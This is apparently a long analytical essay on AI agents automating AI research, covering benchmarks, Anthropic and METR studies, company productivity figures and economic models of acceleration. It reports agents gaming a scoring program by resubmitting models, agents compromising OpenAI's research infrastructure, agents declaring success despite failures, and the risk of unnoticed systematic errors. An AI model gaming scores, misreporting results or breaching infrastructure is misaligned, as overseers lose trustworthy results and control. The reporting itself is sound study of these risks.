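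This competence is recent. In *EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of 461 tasks drawn from published AI papers, leading agents scored 20 to 35% on individual parts of an experiment, such as its design or code, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments. Improving each step can raise the completion rate disproportionately. An agent that gets each of four independent steps right 27% of the time would complete 0.5% of experiments, while one that gets each right 90% of the time would complete 66%.

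The agents did much worse at deciding what their results meant. Both reviewers thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the alarm, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed it, called this "proof by example". Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too early left it with its least interesting ones.

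The agents' tests had low validity, in the sense used above for drug screening, and the agents treated a failed test as proof that the idea was bad. The weaker agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests made a similar mistake when they dropped an idea after one run.

The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews might help train better agents. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

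Neither agent ran out of resources. The one working on personality traits used just over a third of its language-model budget, and the other used about 40%. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Faster or cheaper experiments would have helped these two projects little, because the agents stopped looking for new directions while they still had the budget to try them.

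Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem: it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little for properly testing its chosen solution. It did find a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, but again contributed nothing new.

The sample was very small, with only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they probably don't explain such clear rejections, because the reviewers' specific complaints, such as the hand-picked data, match those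 in the AI reviews.

Technical problems may have mattered more. A bug forced the software to reset one agent five times and the other 14 times, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to test newer models, which could well do better.

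### Ten problems with a score

Researchers at Anthropic gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of problem and got much better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that fix ten common faults in language models. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

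For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark, the program calculated

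share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4, and if any share is zero, so is the mean. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

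The agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The top methods also improved the models' scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because the agents had optimised the other scores directly. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

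A score changes the task in several ways. People had already chosen the fault, defined it as a specific behaviour, built and checked the benchmarks, and decided how much harm to the model's other abilities was acceptable. The agents didn't have to judge whether their evidence was convincing, because a program scored their results. They lost only half an hour on a bad idea, and they could see on the leaderboard when another approach was working better. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents switched from one family of training methods to another once the second scored higher. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to make this kind of change in direction.

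However, the two studies differ in more than whether the task had a score. Anthropic's agents began each attempt with a fresh session and a written record of earlier attempts, and they could build on one another's code. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap that the agents closed from 23% to 17%, though this was a single run. A cleaner comparison would test the same agents, with the same software, on one question with a score and one without.

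A score is also not enough if the agent is too weak. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tried to develop new methods for the problems in five recent papers, using the data, existing methods and test code they were given. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs.

Agents working toward a score can also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the check relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, which may not reveal cheating in future models.

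*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious problem. In research that people find hard to check, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's results don't address this problem, because the agents worked on benchmarks that already existed. Chen and colleagues first published those results as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

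### Anthropic's comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. Each had published on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. At the study's rate of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long cost about $130, not counting GPUs, while a researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

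Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, each building on earlier ones, while each human idea got one attempt. Some human ideas improved safety but failed the check on general abilities, which their inventors might have fixed on a second try. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. That inflation is unlikely to explain their large gains, but it could change which side comes out ahead when scores are close.

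Anthropic's announcement also says that its agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for people. But the 20% is an average across human ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. For a fair comparison, Anthropic could give researchers the same 48 hours, scoring program and leaderboard as the agents. It could also compare the human ideas with each agent's first attempt, which would show whether the agents had better ideas or only more chances to improve them.

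Wen, Qiu and colleagues also reported that agents outperformed people in an earlier project with a measurable target, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen and colleagues then had a weaker model improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. It closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is closer to real development than fixing small models, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten faults.

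### Testing research taste

Agents need some research taste to run the experimental loop by themselves. Part of taste is choosing promising ideas, which is easiest to test by having experts rate proposals. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), with over 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas.

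In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether such ideas worked. They randomly assigned ideas from people and from AI to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers again judged the work blind. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI ideas lost their initial lead.

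An expert's rating of a proposal is therefore another quick test with limited validity. AI ratings may be no better, because *ResearchGym* warns that they correlate poorly with results and that superficial novelty can inflate them. A laboratory that had agents generate thousands of ideas and pick the most impressive ones could choose ideas that only sound good. However, Si and his co-authors used a model from 2024, and newer models may propose better ideas.

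Chen and colleagues tested the value of human taste more directly by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and another 30 from directions the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well. When a test takes half an hour, a poor starting point does little harm, because the agents can soon move to something better. The same result would be more surprising in pretraining, where a convincing test can take weeks.

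The agents also tended to choose familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used variations of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods did at least as well on the target score. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method was much better for one fault and worse for another.

The other part of taste is interpreting results, and agents in two studies drew conclusions that their experiments didn't support. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have a chain of six agents take a machine learning project from idea to paper. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI first authors. Recurring problems included agents replacing difficult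 plans with simpler ones and declaring success despite obvious failures. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made nearly the opposite mistake, giving up on ideas after weak evidence against them.

### METR's trials with software developers

The agents discussed so far worked mostly alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR instead measured how much AI tools speed up people. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive with AI just by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

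Developers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. The developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, and worked on large projects they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. It still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

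METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks and AI halves the time for 40 of them, saving 20% of the total time. If she withholds 30 of those 40 tasks, the remaining 70 take 65 hours with AI, and the measured saving is only 7%.

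Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people who relied on AI. The first trial may have had a milder version of this selection problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

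METR believes that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it has only weak evidence of how much faster. Even a precise estimate would cover software tasks that people had already chosen, which are only part of machine learning research.

### What a trial of progress would need

These studies show that agents can write the code, run the experiments and fix most technical problems without help. They can also decide what to try next when a fast, reliable score measures their progress. Agents have not yet shown that they can judge the evidence on an open question well enough to know when to continue, start again or stop. Choosing the problem, the first step in the experimental loop, remains largely untested, because people did this in both Anthropic's study and Kirgis and colleagues'.

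The weak steps matter less if more progress comes from problems with a score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of Kirgis's co-authors, expect rapid progress on such problems, including making existing models more efficient, but doubt that this would lead to broad self-improvement. Algorithmic efficiency is measurable, but the measurement that matters is at large scale, where an agent can't get a new score every half hour.

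None of these studies measured whether a field advanced faster. A company could test this by randomly giving some research teams better agents and comparing how much each team improves algorithmic efficiency over several months. Both groups would need equal staff and experiment compute, so that extra effort didn't affect the comparison. The company would also need to combine each team's changes and test them by training a larger model than the team had used, because gains from separate changes overlap and some disappear in larger models. Teams would have to choose their own projects, since poor project choice is one way agents might fail to help.

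Assigning whole teams avoids the problem of people withholding individual tasks. METR points out that assigning developers rather than tasks would make it even harder to recruit people who refuse to work without AI, and the same would apply to teams. The company could reduce this problem by giving the comparison teams last year's agents instead of none, but it would then learn only how much the newer agents add. It should also measure progress several times, to tell a lasting acceleration from a burst of easy improvements in the first few weeks. Teams could not share their discoveries until the experiment ended, which a company in a competitive market may be unwilling to accept.

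Chance is another obstacle. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, argue that a single run can't characterise an agent, because its behaviour varies. They ran two coding agents in 144 different configurations, and still could run each only once. Research teams vary too, and they are much more expensive to run. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs roughly

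teams in each group = 15.7 · s² / d²

Here d is the natural logarithm of the speed-up, and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of progress across similar teams. If s is 0.5, a team one standard deviation above the median makes about 1.6 times as much progress as the median team. Detecting a doubling in speed then takes about nine teams in each group. Detecting a 20% speed-up takes about 120 in each group, which is probably more than any AI company could spare.

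## What AI developers and their staff report

AI companies keep records of their own research, such as who wrote which code and how long agents ran, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of them. These records cover frontier research that outsiders can rarely observe, but the companies choose what to release. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *When AI Builds AI* that public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary disclosures.

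| What the company measured | Company | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code in a fixed test | Anthropic | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Anthropic | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | Anthropic | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
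| How often Claude's next step beat a researcher's poor one | Anthropic | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent workdays per human workday in research | OpenAI | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |

### Faster tasks

Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In eleven months, its models went from just below a fourfold speed-up to far above it.

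The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already removed most of the inefficiency, METR's best agent gained about 1.5%. Anthropic warns against applying the 52-fold figure to real training. Its test is more useful for comparing its models with one another.

In the company's April 2026 project on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, two researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in roughly a week, while agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents' result has a similar limitation, though, because it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

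Even a real speed-up in one piece of code can have little effect on the whole of training. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025), a system in which language models write and test programs, made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster. A kernel is a small piece of code that does a particular calculation on a chip. Gemini's total training time fell by about 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the share p of training time that the kernel originally took follows from

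p · (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

p ≈ 0.05

The kernel therefore took about 5% of the time, so even an infinitely fast one would have saved only 5%. A 1% saving in training compute raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%. If efficiency triples every year, researchers normally achieve that much in a little over three days. A 1% saving on a $400 million training run is still worth $4 million.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this dilution could turn an acceleration into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by only 9% more, because the other process already accounts for almost all the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues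 expect agents to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures.

### More code

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into the company's codebase that its records attribute to Claude. These records have gaps, and some of the remaining lines come from other software, so the true share is probably higher. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. A rough calculation supports a higher figure. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and writes 20% of it by hand, she types 1.6 times as much as she did then. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct Claude and review its work. If Claude wrote 90% of the code, she would type 0.8 times as much.

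Neither measure shows how useful the code is. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, although the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, though the fixes were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

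Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Claude also checks every proposed code change for defects. When Anthropic applied this check to old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

OpenAI reports a more direct measure of experimentation, the average number of experiments per researcher among those who run any. In August 2026 it was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal, so the agents may have caused only part of the increase.

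### Choosing the next step

To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was told how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

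This comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. These two rates give a rough idea of how Claude would do across all decisions. If a share q of a researcher's decisions are detours, the share of decisions on which Claude would do better is

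0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

If one in ten of a researcher's decisions is a detour, Claude does better than the researcher on 24% of all decisions. It would do better on more than half only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. Claude is therefore far from replacing the researcher's judgement, but it could give a useful second opinion to someone who suspects she is stuck.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is also uncertain. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The judge is a Claude model too, so it may be biased toward suggestions that resemble its own.

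### Autonomy and agents' working time

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's 0-to-5 automation scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from internal records, including Slack messages.

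More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4 in August, and none was at level 5. The share at level 4 could have risen so quickly because many tasks were already just below the threshold. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March rather than under 1% in February, which barely changes the trend.

The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work on which it only collaborates.

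OpenAI set itself the milestone of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal, but it did not say what success rate the goal required. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still save researchers time, but it does not run the experimental loop alone.

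Agents' working hours have grown faster than their independence. By mid-August, the median user of agents in OpenAI's research organisation spent over $600 a day on them at customer prices, and the top tenth spent over $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

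Anthropic published similar figures in an internal study on 16 October. In March, its agents' total working time exceeded its employees' for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), notes that these are hours of computation and tool use, which may not produce anything useful. In some teams, reading all the output from interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week.

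According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Doubling an agent's speed would therefore shorten a session by only 10%, while halving the wait would shorten it by 40%. The share of interactive sessions used for setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

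Running agents also uses chips that could run experiments. OpenAI has stated that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but without the actual figure, one can't tell how much this growth reduces the compute for experiments. By the end of the six months, the share could have been 1%, which would hardly matter, or 10%, which would leave noticeably less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of companies' research spending goes on running models, and they ask companies to publish it.

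### Staff surveys

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer, which also appears in the model's system card (the safety document published with it), was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work such as the 800 fixes. METR's survey of technical workers in May found a lower range, 1.4 to 2 times.

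Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below four. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant. People may remember the tasks where AI saved a day and forget the hours they spent checking its work. They also have to imagine doing their current job without AI, which some haven't done for a year or more. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's safety case for an earlier model, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

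By October, some employees claimed in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. This figure can't be compared with the earlier median, because it is the top of the range and people chose whether to answer. Even the highest estimates could be honest, though, since a researcher who mostly codes may gain far more than a colleague who spends the day deciding which results to believe.

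### The measured pace of progress

If research had sped up as much as these surveys suggest, models should be improving much faster. Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks, adjusted for their difficulty, into one score for each model. The best score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. If the pace had doubled, it would have risen by around 30 points in the past year. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress.

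The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreting the company's results on real research tasks as flat. According to OpenAI's internal records, agents' success rate on researchers' requests rose between January and July. Those requests change as researchers learn what agents can do, so a fixed set of tasks is better for comparing models. Neither measure shows how fast OpenAI's research is advancing overall.

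Anthropic cites METR's time horizons for agents' tasks as evidence that progress has sped up. These now double about every four months instead of every seven, or 1.75 times as fast. However, in the company's own examples, growth was fastest before agents wrote most of its code. Its models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to tasks of an hour and a half a year later, doubling every 2.7 months. Over the following year they reached 12 hours, doubling every four months. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but there is no sign in these examples that agents made time horizons grow faster.

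The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from a study METR conducted inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR had access to staff, information on training and compute, and results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

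METR concluded that growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people rather than working by itself, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. This fits METR's earlier objection that Anthropic's safety case left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

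The result deserves more weight than the surveys because METR measured models instead of asking people how productive they felt. But outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may improve faster on these than on others. Progress in the earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like an acceleration.

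METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's steady trend. Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, while METR examined Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's own benchmark index. *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes on the organisation, explains that Anthropic adapted the public index and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results connect the two versions for their scores to be directly comparable. Anthropic could also have sped up while others did not. A near-doubling at Anthropic also fits the company's September statement, since 1.9 is slightly below two and the acceleration may not yet count as sustained. But if the whole industry had sped up as much as METR believes Anthropic did, the steady rise in Epoch AI's index would be hard to explain.

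### Why progress has sped up less than work

Bottlenecks probably explain much of the difference between a fourfold gain in people's output and a gain in progress of twofold or less. Agents wait for people, and people can't read everything the agents produce. OpenAI adds that compute limits research and may limit it more as other constraints ease. Quadrupling labour with the same experiment compute multiplies research effort by only about 1.5 to 2 under the labour-and-compute formula above, depending on the weights and on how easily labour replaces compute. Anthropic staff's estimate of their own output and METR's estimate of the company's progress could therefore both be roughly right.

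The comparisons also use different baselines. Anthropic asked staff to compare their output with what they would produce without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with a period when people already used chatbots and early coding agents. METR's baseline therefore already included some of the gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

AI may also be making up for research problems that are getting harder. By the worked estimate above, research effort has roughly tripled every year while algorithmic efficiency grew fairly steadily. If a company needs effort to triple to maintain its pace, and its staff and chips only double it, agents would have to raise effort by another 50% to prevent a slowdown. Epoch AI's index would look steady even though agents were contributing a lot. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same year without agents. It explains a steady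 trend better than it explains METR's near-doubling, which would mean that agents more than made up for any increase in difficulty at Anthropic.

Some of the benefit may not have appeared yet. Better research reaches the public only after a company has trained a model with the new methods, tested it and released it. The final training run alone can take months. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in total working time only in June 2026, so models released by September can reflect only a little of the work done since then. METR had access to unreleased models, which reduced this delay and may be one reason it found more acceleration than the public index shows. If the delay is important, Epoch AI's index should start to rise noticeably faster in 2027.

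Poor measurement also accounts for some of the gap. Agent hours, lines of code and automation levels describe activity, and each can increase a great deal without affecting the next model. A benchmark index is also an imperfect measure of progress, since a 10-point gain may require more research at the top of the scale than lower down. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill say they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence for bottlenecks in current work is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how long they will last. If agents learned to check one another's work reliably, for example, people might have to read much less of it.

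### OpenAI's training restrictions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its research for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then later restored it under much tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Until 6 August, most of the remaining experiments with models in the class of Astra, its most advanced model, were tests of the new safeguards.

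On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions that applied only to Astra, after finding early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had accounted for about a quarter of the compute in the analysed workloads, and that total compute fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect if compute was scarce.

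These figures predate OpenAI's broader pause in September, and they show where the compute went but not whether researchers made fewer discoveries. OpenAI could reveal more about what its best agents contribute by publishing how many improvements its teams found before, during and after a pause that also kept researchers from using those agents.

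## Models of the total speed-up

Companies' records show how much work agents do, but estimating how much this speeds up progress requires a model. Economists and other researchers have built several such models since 2025. Their estimates range from a one-time gain of less than 50% to ten years of progress in a single year, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

### Partial automation

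In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) describes a laboratory with a fixed budget and many different tasks. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The laboratory uses a machine wherever it costs less than a person for the same output. How much AI speeds up research then depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

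Jones measures bottlenecks with a parameter that works like ρ in the labour-and-compute formula. He mostly sets it to −1, which makes the elasticity of substitution between tasks 0.5. In earlier work, he and a co-author estimated about −1 for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, though they compared different teams of people, not people with machines. With this value,

speed-up = 1 / [h(1 − c) + c · (1 − h(1 − g)) / (g√m)]²

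Here c is the share of research spending that goes on machines today, and g is the share of tasks that machines already perform. AI then takes over more tasks until people keep only a fraction h of those they do now, and the average productivity of machines rises m-fold. Jones takes c to be a third, because labour makes up about two thirds of R&D spending, and assumes that g is a half. If AI takes over 80% of people's tasks and machines become ten times as productive, then h is 0.2, m is 10 and

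speed-up = 1 / [0.133 + 0.190]² ≈ 9.6

The table gives the result for other cases.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines no more productive | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

If AI takes over no new tasks, even infinitely productive machines only slightly more than double the pace of research. Under Amdahl's law, making a third of the work instantaneous gives a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory in Jones's model gains another factor of 1.5 by hiring people with the money it saves on machines, for a total of 2.25. Taking over more tasks helps much more. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of people's tasks, however good it is at them.

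If AI completely took over a quarter of people's tasks, about the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, the formula would give a maximum speed-up of fourfold. But this limit assumes that every machine in the laboratory becomes infinitely productive, including the chips that run experiments. If only the newly automated tasks become instantaneous, the maximum is about 1.4 times, close to the 1.35 calculated earlier from Anthropic's index.

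Jones calculates only the immediate change in pace. If ideas get harder to find, some of the gain disappears later. His model also takes the improvement in AI as given, but at an AI company, the research itself produces that improvement.

### Feedback from better AI to faster research

Suppose researchers at an AI company raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Their models become more capable, the more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort raises efficiency again. If this further gain is more than 1%, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues write this as a product of three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another:

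returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

This is the earlier condition that s·r must exceed 1, with the feedback s split into two measurable parts. Automating all research doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because with steeply diminishing returns each new machine could be a smaller improvement than the last. This possibility is an objection to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

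To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, treating one point as one unit on a logarithmic scale. Across past models, doubling training compute has gone with about 4.5 more points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. That leaves x, the response of research effort to capability:

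1 × x × 6.5 > 1

x > 0.15

Each additional index point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added

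ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

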